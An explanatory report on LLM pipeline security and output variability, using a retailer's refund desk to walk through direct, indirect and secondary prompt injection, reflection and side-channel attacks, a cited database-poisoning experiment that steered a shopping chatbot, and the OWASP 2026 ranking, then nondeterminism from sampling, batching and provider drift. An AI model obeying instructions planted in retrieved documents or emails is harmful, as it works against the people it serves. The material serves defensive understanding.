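# Unpredictable outputs and attack surfaces in software pipelines built on large language models

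## What an LLM pipeline is and who can put text into it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM pipeline is a larger program that combines one or more calls to such a model with ordinary steps such as reading a file, searching a database, calling a payment service or drawing a web page. Other software in the pipeline prepares the model's input and acts on its output. Each step, whether or not it calls a model, is a stage with a defined input and output.

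Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, similarly define an LLM system by its parts: the model, a user interface, databases, modules that process input and output, and APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another). They conclude that a security review has to cover the weaknesses of every part, including ordinary software bugs.

Pipelines surprise their builders by giving odd or inconsistent results on inputs that looked routine, and by letting outsiders steer them or learn things from them through connections that nobody had recognized as entry points. Both problems depend on how text moves between stages, so it helps to follow one piece of text all the way through.

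### The stages of a support desk

A customer emails a retailer's support desk to complain about a faulty kettle and attaches the invoice as a PDF. The retailer has automated the rest of the process.

1. Input preparation receives the raw email and the PDF and emits plain text. Ordinary code strips the formatting from the email and pulls the words out of the attachment, with character-recognition software if the invoice is a scan. A first model call then boils the result down to a summary of a few lines.
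2. Retrieval receives the summary and emits passages from the retailer's own files. For the kettle these might be the refund policy on kitchen goods and two earlier tickets about the same model.
3. Prompt assembly receives the summary and the passages and emits one long text. The developer has written a template with instructions (decide whether the policy allows a refund, answer in this format), and code pastes the other material into the gaps. Everything the model gets in one call makes up its context.
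4. The main model call receives the context and emits tokens. In the support desk these form a reply to the customer and a refund request in JSON, a notation for labelled fields such as an order number and an amount.
5. Parsing receives the model's raw text and emits structured data. Code finds the JSON, checks that it is well formed and reads out the fields.
6. The API call receives the fields and emits a request to the payment service, which returns a result. Developers speak of a tool call when the surrounding program treats a model's output as a request to run a function in this way.
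7. The reply stage receives the model's answer and emits a web page. The customer opens it in a browser, and so do the desk's staff. The page has a box for follow-up questions, which go back to the model.
8. Storage receives the complaint, the summary, the reply and the record of the refund, and emits a saved ticket.

The last stage feeds the second one, since next month's retrieval may well pick up this month's ticket.

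Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, wrote a shorter version of this chain as a set of functions. The user sends a query $P_U$. The application extracts the useful part, $f(P_U)$, looks up related information, $g(f(P_U))$, and combines the two into the prompt that goes to the model:

$$P_A = \alpha(P_U,\ g(f(P_U)))$$

The model returns a raw response $R_L$, and the application turns it into the answer that the user sees, $R_A = \beta(R_L)$.

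The notation helps us work out who can change each term. Whoever runs the application, or has broken into it, controls all four functions. Someone who can only write to the database controls what $g$ returns. The model's provider and the user would both have trouble noticing these changes, because the provider receives $P_A$ but never sees $P_U$, and the user receives $R_A$ but never sees $R_L$.

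Jiang and colleagues tested this on a shopping chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 50 queries from customers who wanted help choosing between two products. The attacker wanted the chatbot to favour one of the products. Without an attack, the chatbot gave a biased answer to 2% of queries with GPT-3.5 and to none with GPT-4. When an attacker inside the application rewrote the customer's query, those rates rose to 62% and 99%. Tampering with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, raised them to 97% and 100%.

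The experiment with an outside attacker is closer to the threat most pipelines face. This attacker could only poison the shop's database, and tried to get toxic content into the reply. The attack worked on 78% or 84% of queries with GPT-3.5 and on 88% or 100% with GPT-4, depending on how explicit the planted instructions were. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the route does not depend on the model. The attacker reached the customer through a database lookup, without touching the query or the code. It is also a little worrying that GPT-4, the stronger model, followed the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 in nearly every condition.

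Several parties besides the developer can put text into the support desk's main model call. The customer writes the email, and the invoice may come from a third-party seller. Staff write the policy, perhaps with paragraphs from a supplier. Other customers wrote the earlier tickets. A model wrote the summary from the customer's words. All of this text goes into one context, though only the developer was supposed to give instructions.

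Jiang and colleagues assumed that users are honest, so the defence they proposed was digital signatures, which let the user and the model check where a message came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. A support desk cannot make that assumption, and signatures would not stop a hostile complaint because it would carry a valid signature.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases have a version of this problem, and a good fix for it called a parameterised query. To look up the status of an order, a program can send the database a query with a placeholder, such as `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?`, and send the customer's order number separately. The database parses the command before it uses the value, so the value cannot become part of the command, whatever characters it contains. If a customer enters a fragment of database code as an order number, the database searches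 for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

In a model call, prompt assembly joins the developer's instructions, the policy and the complaint into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes each next token from the whole sequence. Developers mark off the complaint with headings and delimiters, and model vendors train their models to give more weight to text labelled as the developer's than to text labelled as a document. This helps, often a lot. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned from training examples, whereas the database's parser separates instructions from data by a built-in rule.

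Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo made the same comparison in an interview with ReversingLabs, a software security firm. He said that with no equivalent of the parameterised query, "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known list of LLM risks, told ReversingLabs that three years ago prompt injection seemed comparable to the database attacks that careful programmers can largely avoid, but he now thinks that assumption was false.

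Even with better labels, a further difficulty would remain, because a complaint, unlike an order number, can contain requests that the support desk exists to act on, such as "Please refund the card I paid with and write to my new address". Whether such a request is an attack depends on whether the developer meant to let customers make it, which cannot be determined from the wording of the complaint.

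### Five kinds of attack

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that an LLM often carries old web vulnerabilities between a server and a user's browser. Much of the research on LLM security instead treats the model as the place where an attack ends. Their view is more useful for a pipeline, and it means that classifying an attack requires knowing more than what the attacker typed.

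Direct prompt injection is an attack in which the person using the system types instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, a customer might use the follow-up box to tell the model to ignore its refund limit. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) defines prompt injection more broadly as any input, including a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. By that definition, a customer can inject a prompt by accident, for instance by pasting in an old email thread in which someone asks the reader to disregard everything above.

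In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are inside material that the model has to process, such as an email, a web page or the kettle invoice. Someone other than the user may have written the text, and the user may be the victim. The same support desk customer could attempt both kinds of injection, directly by sending the model a message or indirectly by submitting a document for it to summarise.

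Two of the terms still to come, "secondary injection" and "reflection", have no settled meaning in this field.

From here on, secondary injection means an attack whose instructions are in one stage's output or storage and take effect at a later model call. Some writers call it second-order injection. Text in the invoice might survive the summary and influence the refund decision in the main model call. Or it might have no effect in the saved ticket until another customer's complaint causes the retrieval stage to fetch it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the second case, without naming it separately, as an injection in persistent memory or a retrieval store that outlasts the session and contaminates every later interaction that draws on that store.

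"Reflection" has even more meanings. Web security people use it for a site that includes part of a request in the page it returns, network engineers for traffic that an attacker bounces off a third party's server, and machine learning researchers for a model that reviews its own answer. In this report, a reflection attack is one in which the pipeline sends attacker-supplied text, private data or traffic back out while answering a request. Examples would be a reply page that showed a link the attacker had planted, or one that sent another customer's address to a server the attacker controls. Security engineers use "exfiltration" for moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it.

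A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or message size, that reveals information the system does not output directly. Someone on the same network as the support desk's staff might learn something about a reply from the sizes of its encrypted messages, without reading the reply or putting any text into the pipeline.

These kinds overlap, and a single attack can start as one kind and end as another. The table sorts them by the three things a defender needs to know.

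| Attack | Where the text enters | Where it takes effect | What the attacker can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's own message | The model call that answers the message | The reply |
| Indirect prompt injection | An email, attachment, web page or retrieved file | The model call that processes the material | Often nothing, unless an action such as a refund reaches the attacker |
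| Secondary injection | The same places, and from there a summary, a saved ticket or a memory | A later model call, sometimes in another person's session | Often nothing until the later call |
| Reflection attack | Any of the above, or an ordinary request | The reply page, an outgoing message or a web request | The text, data or traffic that the pipeline sends out |
| Side channel | Nowhere, though some attackers send probing requests of their own | Nowhere: the pipeline's answers stay the same | Timing, message sizes and delays |

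The last column is easy to overlook. An attacker who plants instructions in an invoice usually cannot see the context, the summary or the JSON, which makes the attack harder. Reflection matters partly because it gives the attacker something to look at.

### The OWASP ranking for 2026

The most widely cited ranking of such risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. It released the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August 2026. Earlier versions were based on a vote among practitioners. In this one, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the vote counted for 75% of the weight and records of real incidents for 25%. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms,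 and that its classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. The project leads deliberately kept the data's share small so that one noisy year of data could not overturn practitioners' judgment.

In its announcement, OWASP (2026) mentions thousands of real-world incidents but gives no weights or totals. The exact figures come from Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs, whose accounts of the full document agree.

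Prompt injection ranked first again, and sensitive information disclosure ranked second. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other components without checking or cleaning it, fell furthest, from fifth to tenth. This risk applies to much of what happens in the support desk after the model call.

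Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, attributed the entry's drop in the ranking to other entries becoming more urgent. The drop does not show that output handling has become safer, and the entry's scope has grown. Invicti notes that OWASP now includes in this entry display software that automatically fetches links in a model's output, which can leak data. Labelling may also have contributed to the drop. Singh and colleagues map improper output handling to weakness classes that long predate LLMs, and an analyst who finds one of these flaws behind a chatbot may well record it as an ordinary web bug.

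By contrast, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, as Coker reports from OWASP's document. The project leads attribute this to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice injections or kept quiet about them, or if analysts filed them under the damage they caused. The explanation also fits poorly with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

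Filing each incident under a single entry is probably a serious problem, because the ten entries are of different kinds. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language account, describes how OWASP arranges them in three rings. Prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoned data or models are entry points. Hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vector search, improper output handling and excessive agency are amplifiers. Data disclosure, runaway consumption and misinformation are impacts. An attack on the support desk could begin with an injection in the invoice, pass through careless handling of the reply and end with another customer's data on a stranger's server. This one incident fits three entries, and its effect on the ranking depends on which one the classifier picks.

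So the list shows what practitioners worry about, roughly corrected by publicly recorded incidents. Builders can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is, because nobody has counted the pipelines in use or the attempts that failed. Its most informative result may be misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, which Invicti says is the widest gap in the list. According to Help Net Security, the project leads explIain the ranking by noting that model outputs now drive tool calls, generate code and authorise actions, so a system acts on a wrong answer. The support desk, for example, could refund the wrong amount without any attack.

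## Why the same request can produce different outputs

The support desk can also refund the wrong amount one time and the right amount the next. Suppose the developer saves the exact context that the main model call received for the kettle complaint and sends it to the model ten more times. Nine of the replies might contain a refund request, and the tenth a question to the customer about the order number. The text was the same each time, so the difference arose after the text left the developer's program.

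The same request can produce different outputs for three reasons. The software that picks tokens may pick them partly at random. The provider's servers may do the model's arithmetic in a slightly different order. Or the provider may have changed the model or the servers since the last request. Developers often try to prevent all three by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but that only removes the random picking.

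### Random sampling

To produce the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For a token with score $z_i$ the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. A separate piece of code, the decoder, picks a token and appends it to the context, and the model scores the candidates for the next position.

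*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a simplified example of a refund desk much like the retailer's, in which the model has only four tokens to choose from. Each token stands for an action, and the tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Action | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
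| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At a temperature of 1, a decoder that draws at random from these probabilities escalates the case about one time in five, even though looking up the order is clearly the most probable choice. Later stages then act on whichever token the decoder drew. Many decoders also remove less probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.99.

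The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. A sampled reply is repeatable if the seed, context, software and probabilities are all the same. But the seed fixes only the draws, so a small change in the probabilities can still change the reply. In the example above, a draw of 0.6365 selects the lookup at a temperature of 1, but the same draw selects escalation if the lookup's probability falls from 0.637 to 0.636.

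Lowering the temperature magnifies the differences between scores. The odds of the lookup against escalation are $e^{(2.5-1.35)/T}$, which is about 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and nearly 100,000 to 1 at 0.1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software instead takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. A fixed rule, such as taking the first token in the vocabulary, breaks any ties. This involves no random draw, so the same context should always give the same reply.

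### Floating-point addition and batch size

In practice, the same request often produces different outputs because the model's scores can change a little from one request to the next. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each addition. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each score in a language model comes from many long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change its last digits.

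When a language model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), the low-level programs involved, called kernels, normally add numbers in a fixed order if the input has a fixed shape. Running the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, therefore rejects a popular explanation of why outputs differ in ordinary use. According to that explanation, GPUs do many additions at once and add each result to the total as it finishes, so the order can change between runs.

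The shape of the input changes with the size of the batch, which is the group of requests from different users that a server processes together to use its hardware fully. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each processor core whole sums to work on, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition. A request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other requests arrive at the same moment, even though no text leaks between them. A computation has batch invariance if its output for one request doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

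The company tested this with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It asked the model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

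Replacing the kernels removed all of the variation, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The figure of 80 is harder to generalise from because it comes from one prompt, one model and one server.

Running requests one at a time isn't a complete cure either. Many servers keep a prefix cache, which stores intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a test of this with every request issued alone, so that grouping could not vary. A cached opening changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which again changes the shape of the arithmetic, and cached and uncached versions of a request could diverge. The same paper cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. (Batching and caching also change how long a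 reply takes, which gives attackers something to measure.)

### How often a reply changes

Small risks per token add up over a long reply. Suppose that each token has an independent 0.1% chance of changing between two runs. The chance that a 500-token reply stays the same is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

so about 39% of replies would change somewhere. At 1% per token, fewer than one reply in a hundred would survive intact. And the first changed token becomes part of the context for every later one, so the rest of the reply may go a different way entirely.

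The assumption that tokens change independently and at one rate is clearly wrong for any single prompt. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 Feynman texts, whereas a uniform rate of 0.1% would have produced about 100 changes among those 102,000 tokens. The arithmetic shifts scores by tiny amounts, so it can change which token is chosen only where the top two candidates are nearly tied, and those places are mostly the same from run to run.

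Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They ran fixed pieces of text through it alone and then in a batch of 32. The top-scoring next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other. If those two tokens were the only options, a gap of 0.05 would mean probabilities of about 51% and 49%. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing, as Thinking Machines Lab's account predicts.

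Those figures are for float16, a 16-bit number format. With bfloat16, another common 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, 320 positions changed. With 32-bit numbers none did, but using them roughly doubles memory and computation. The researchers also found that some input lengths gave batch-invariant results by accident. In bfloat16, scores for 512-token inputs were the same at every batch size they tried, while at 384 tokens about half the positions had slightly different scores in batches of 8 or 16. A developer who tests at only one length could therefore see perfect repeatability and wrongly assume it holds at other lengths.

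For a mixed set of prompts, the simple formula is surprisingly accurate. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty generated answers to 256 school mathematics questions with a fine-tuned version of the small model, batching changed 197 of roughly 30,000 tokens. At that rate, and with an average answer length of 119 tokens, the formula predicts that 54% of the answers would change, and 53.8% did. A developer could reasonably use it to estimate how many replies in a day's varied traffic will differ on a second run, but not to predict whether the reply to the kettle complaint will.

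### Measuring the probabilities themselves

A disturbance to a model's probabilities is visible in the text only when it changes a token, so Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, in batches of 2 to 16, and filled the rest of each batch with randomly chosen exam questions. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared the runs only up to the first token that differed, so that every comparison used the same preceding text.

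Most probabilities barely moved. About 90% of them varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only around 1% varied by as much as 5%. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers recorded the top ten candidates at each position and most of those had almost no chance of appearing. Variation was significant for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 0.1 to 0.9. The effect fades gradually, so neither boundary is sharp.)

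The softmax formula explains the pattern. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but at a temperature of 1 a small change $\delta$ in a token's score changes its probability by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the probability $p$ is 0.5, 0.16 when $p$ is 0.2 or 0.8, and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. These differences come from the formula itself, which helps explain why Fu and colleagues found similar results across models and processors.

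How much the middle range of probabilities matters depends on the decoder. With greedy decoding, a token at 0.8 is unlikely to be displaced by one at 0.2, and only near-ties are likely to flip. With random sampling, any shift in the probabilities can move a seeded draw across a boundary, even without a near-tie. Without a fixed seed, though, the ordinary randomness of sampling would usually outweigh the numerical effect. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating a reply's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run, which would take much less compute than repeating the request many times.

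The two groups found different effects of batch size. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches for every model and processor, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. They measured different things on models of very different sizes, which may explain the difference. Fu and colleagues used only one GPU at a time, whereas large commercial models run on many, so variation in hosted services may be higher than they measured.

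### Training a model to avoid near-ties

If near-ties are the problem, one could try to train a model to have fewer of them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective $L_{CE}$, which rewards correct predictions:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\right)$$

Here $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the two highest scores, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the gap between the two scores is smaller than the margin $m$. The researchers set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of the disturbance they measured, because in the worst case the highest score falls by that percentile value while the second-highest rises by the same amount.

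Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics questions, the penalty cut the number of changed tokens by 35%, from 197 to 128, and the share of changed answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. But accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining token changes occurred at the same typical gap between the top two tokens as before, 0.125, so training had made near-ties rarer but the remaining ones no less likely to produce a change. The benefit disappeared when the mathematics-trained model was tested on programming tasks.

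All the training used models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, so nobody has shown that the method works on a large model. Even if it does, it makes answers somewhat more repeatable but less often correct, which seems like a bad trade for most pipelines.

### Changes behind a stable API address

The causes described so far can produce different outputs even when the server stays the same, but the provider can also change the system. A pipeline that uses a hosted model sends its requests to a fixed web address and specifies the model by name. The provider can update the system that handles those requests without changing the address or the name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists the model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure among the things that providers update this way, and calls the resulting unintended changes behavioural drift.

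Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A change in the formatting around the code would be enough to stop it running, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at programming. But a formatting change is just as damaging to a pipeline that has to parse the output.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded replies from its Claude models in August and September of that year.

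On August 5, Anthropic began misrouting 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer contexts. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share was much lower for customers who used the model through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

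The second fault was a misconfiguration deployed on August 25. It sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so replies to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2.

The third fault combined a change to the code that picks tokens with an older compiler bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround in August because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, which would look like ordinary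 sampling to a customer.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and none of the faults was a deliberate change to a model. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic ran the servers and still took weeks to find the causes, so a customer who could see only the replies would have had very little chance of finding them.

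### Pinning, regression tests and deterministic kernels

Version pinning means requesting a specific dated release of a model instead of a general name that the provider can point at something newer. It takes almost no effort and prevents the most obvious surprise, an unexpected change of model, until the provider retires the release. But it keeps only the model constant, and Anthropic's three faults were all in the software and servers around it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI offers a seed and a "system fingerprint", a label that helps customers track changes in its backend, but promises only "mostly consistent" results. A developer who sees the fingerprint change still has to find out whether the backend change matters.

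Developers usually check outputs with regression tests, rerunning a fixed set of requests with known requirements whenever something may have changed. Chishti and colleagues propose grouping the tests by the harm that a failure would do, with a separate threshold for each group. In their example, a programming assistant must pass 95% of its database tests, produce valid JSON every time and commit no security violations. A single average over all the tests could be high even if the assistant sometimes produced invalid JSON.

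One study ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. It found notable failures, mostly in structured output. One model returned JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra fields. The study also reports a database function that passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, and suggests a silent infrastructure change as the reason. The evidence for such a change is weak, because the study used the public chat website, which gave no control over sampling, and some of its other prompts also passed on some runs and failed on others.

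Three to five runs per prompt are too few to separate drift from ordinary variation. A prompt that succeeds 95% of the time will pass five runs in a row 77% of the time. Rare faults are even harder to catch. At the initial rate of 0.8%, a suite of 125 requests would have contained one misrouted request on average, but because the routing was sticky, it would more likely have contained none or several. More runs would help, but the developer has to pay for each one. Developers can test a new release before adopting it, but a change the provider makes behind the same model name is already live when they test it. For those changes, they need continuous tests and a fallback, such as a second model or a human.

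Anyone who runs their own servers can address the numerical cause at its source by installing batch-invariant kernels, but customers of a hosted model can't. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller Qwen model, the standard software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 replies, a first deterministic version took 55 and an improved one took 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the change from 26 to 42 seconds as a 61.5% drop in throughput, but that is the increase in running time, and throughput fell by about 38%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the adoption of the kernels in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%. But SGLang's developers ran their speed tests with the prefix cache switched off, as *Same Request, Different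 Answer* points out, so the figure may not hold for servers that rely on one.

Batch-invariant kernels can cause much larger slowdowns in unfavourable conditions. *CoRun* (2026) reports that matrix multiplications took up to 36.2 times as long with these kernels, though this is the worst case for one operation, not a whole reply. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), ten ordinary requests shared a server with an eleventh that required deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

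Both papers propose ways around this. CoRun pads batches to a standard shape, because most ordinary kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of fixed shape. LLM-42 generates text with the fast kernels, checks it with deterministic ones and rolls back when the two disagree, which mainly slows the requests that need repeatable output. For a company that runs its own models, either approach seems more practical than slowing down every request, particularly if only a few stages, such as the refund decision, have to be repeatable.

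### The case for keeping some variation

Joshi and colleagues object to the aim of making output deterministic. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over possible replies, and that looking at only one reply hides how uncertain the model is. Some methods depend on variation between replies. Self-consistency, for instance, samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer, which improves accuracy on mathematics tests. In safety testing, a harmful reply that appears once in 200 samples may never appear under greedy decoding, so a tester who looks only at greedy replies will underestimate the risk.

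This is a good argument against testing a pipeline with one run per prompt, but a weak one against batch-invariant kernels. Those kernels remove the variation caused by other people's traffic but still allow random sampling, so a tester using fixed seeds could draw 200 varied replies and reproduce any of them later. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between identical text, a stable distribution of replies and a stable meaning, and stable meaning is usually what matters for a support desk. The wording of an apology can vary as long as the refund amount doesn't, so a regression test should compare the amount in the JSON and ignore the phrasing.

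Variation in outputs can both hinder and help an attacker. Joshi and colleagues point out that a deterministic system makes an exploit reliable once someone has found it. With sampling, the same exploit may fail on its next use, but an attacker who can resend a request gets a new output each time. An attack that works on 2% of attempts has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50.

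## How errors and variation travel between stages

The support desk's first model call might write "faulty kettle" in its summary on one run and "broken kettle" on the next. A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but it can affect the retrieval stage, which scores every passage in the retailer's files for similarity to the summary and keeps only the best few. If two passages are nearly tied for the last place, one word can change which one is kept. "Faulty" might retrieve the policy on manufacturing defects, which allows a refund, and "broken" the policy on accidental damage, which doesn't. The main model call then applies whichever policy it receives.

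The word mattered because retrieval makes an all-or-nothing choice. Pipelines contain many such choices. Code might run a web search only if a model sets a field to "yes", or send a complaint to a human only if a model rates its urgency above 7 out of 10. Most small changes upstream don't affect these choices. But when a value is close to a cut-off, a small change can send the request down a different branch, with different tool calls.

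### Measuring what each stage passes on

In *QUIVER* (2026), Nilayam and Nayak measure this by running a pipeline several times on the same input and comparing each stage's outputs between runs. They calculate the distance between two outputs differently depending on the type of output. For a field with fixed options, such as "approve" or "escalate", the distance is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they don't. For sets of retrieved passages, it is the fraction of distinct passages that appear in only one of the two sets. Two sets of three passages with two in common contain four distinct passages, so they are 0.5 apart. For free text, a small model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance depends on the angle between the two vectors.

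An edge is a connection between a stage and a later stage that uses its output. Its sensitivity is the average of the downstream change divided by the upstream change:

$$\sigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_j}{d_i}\right]$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between two outputs of the earlier stage, and $d_j$ is the distance between the matching outputs of the later one. The average leaves out pairs in which the earlier output barely changed, because dividing by a distance near zero gives very large ratios. An edge with a sensitivity above 1 amplifies changes, and one with a sensitivity below 1 reduces them.

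Multiplying the sensitivities along a path gives the effect from one end to the other. Suppose the support desk has a sensitivity of 1.5 from the summary to the retrieved passages, 0.6 from the passages to the refund decision and 1.2 from the decision to the reply. A change of 0.10 in the summary becomes 0.15 in the passages, 0.09 in the decision and 0.108 in the reply. The product is

$$1.5 \times 0.6 \times 1.2 = 1.08$$

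so the change ends up 8% larger than it began, although the middle edge shrinks it.

The product is valid only if an edge treats small and large changes alike, and it covers only one route between two stages. It is also an average across runs. On any one run, a decision to approve or refuse can't change by 0.09, because it either flips or stays the same.

For flips, Nilayam and Nayak define a second quantity, the bifurcation threshold, which is the smallest change in a stage's output that makes the rest of the pipeline take a different path, such as calling a different tool. A stage can have both a low sensitivity and a low threshold, in which case it looks harmless on average but occasionally changes everything after it.

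### Two production pipelines at temperature zero

Nilayam and Nayak applied these measures to two business chat systems in production, System P and System Q. Both ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed. In System P, a rewriter turns the user's message into search queries, a discovery stage searches company documents, a knowledge graph and the web, a planner chooses the next action in up to five rounds, and a composer writes the answer. The researchers ran 500 inputs through it three times each, producing 1,500 traces (records of every stage's output). For System Q, they used 1,497 traces from production traffic, which gave 24,693 pairs of runs on the same input.

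Despite the settings, 92.4% of the System P pairs differed in at least one stage's output, presumably because of the batching effects described earlier. Most of these differences were only in content, but in 12.9% of pairs the pipeline also chose different next steps, compared with 25.1% in System Q.

Average sensitivity can overstate how much a typical change in one stage affects the next. On the edge from System P's rewriter to its discovery stage, the ratio of change in the search results to change in the queries averaged 1.128, but its median was only 0.650. System P had two edges with averages above 1. On these, between 52% and 65% of pairs had a ratio below 1, while 12% to 23% had a ratio above 1.5, with a maximum of about 7. The search usually absorbs part of the change, but occasionally a single different word in a query pushes documents across the retrieval cut-off and the results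 change a lot. Similarly, an edge with a ratio of 0.5 in 80% of pairs and 3.5 in the other 20% would average 1.1, even though no pair had that ratio.

Path products did predict average effects well. The route from rewriter to discovery to planner to composer has a product of $1.128 \times 0.295 \times 1.069 = 0.356$, and the measured effect of the rewriter on the composer was 0.366. So most differences in the queries had faded by the time the composer wrote its answer. This is reassuring for typical runs, but averages are little help in judging the minority of runs in which the search results changed sharply.

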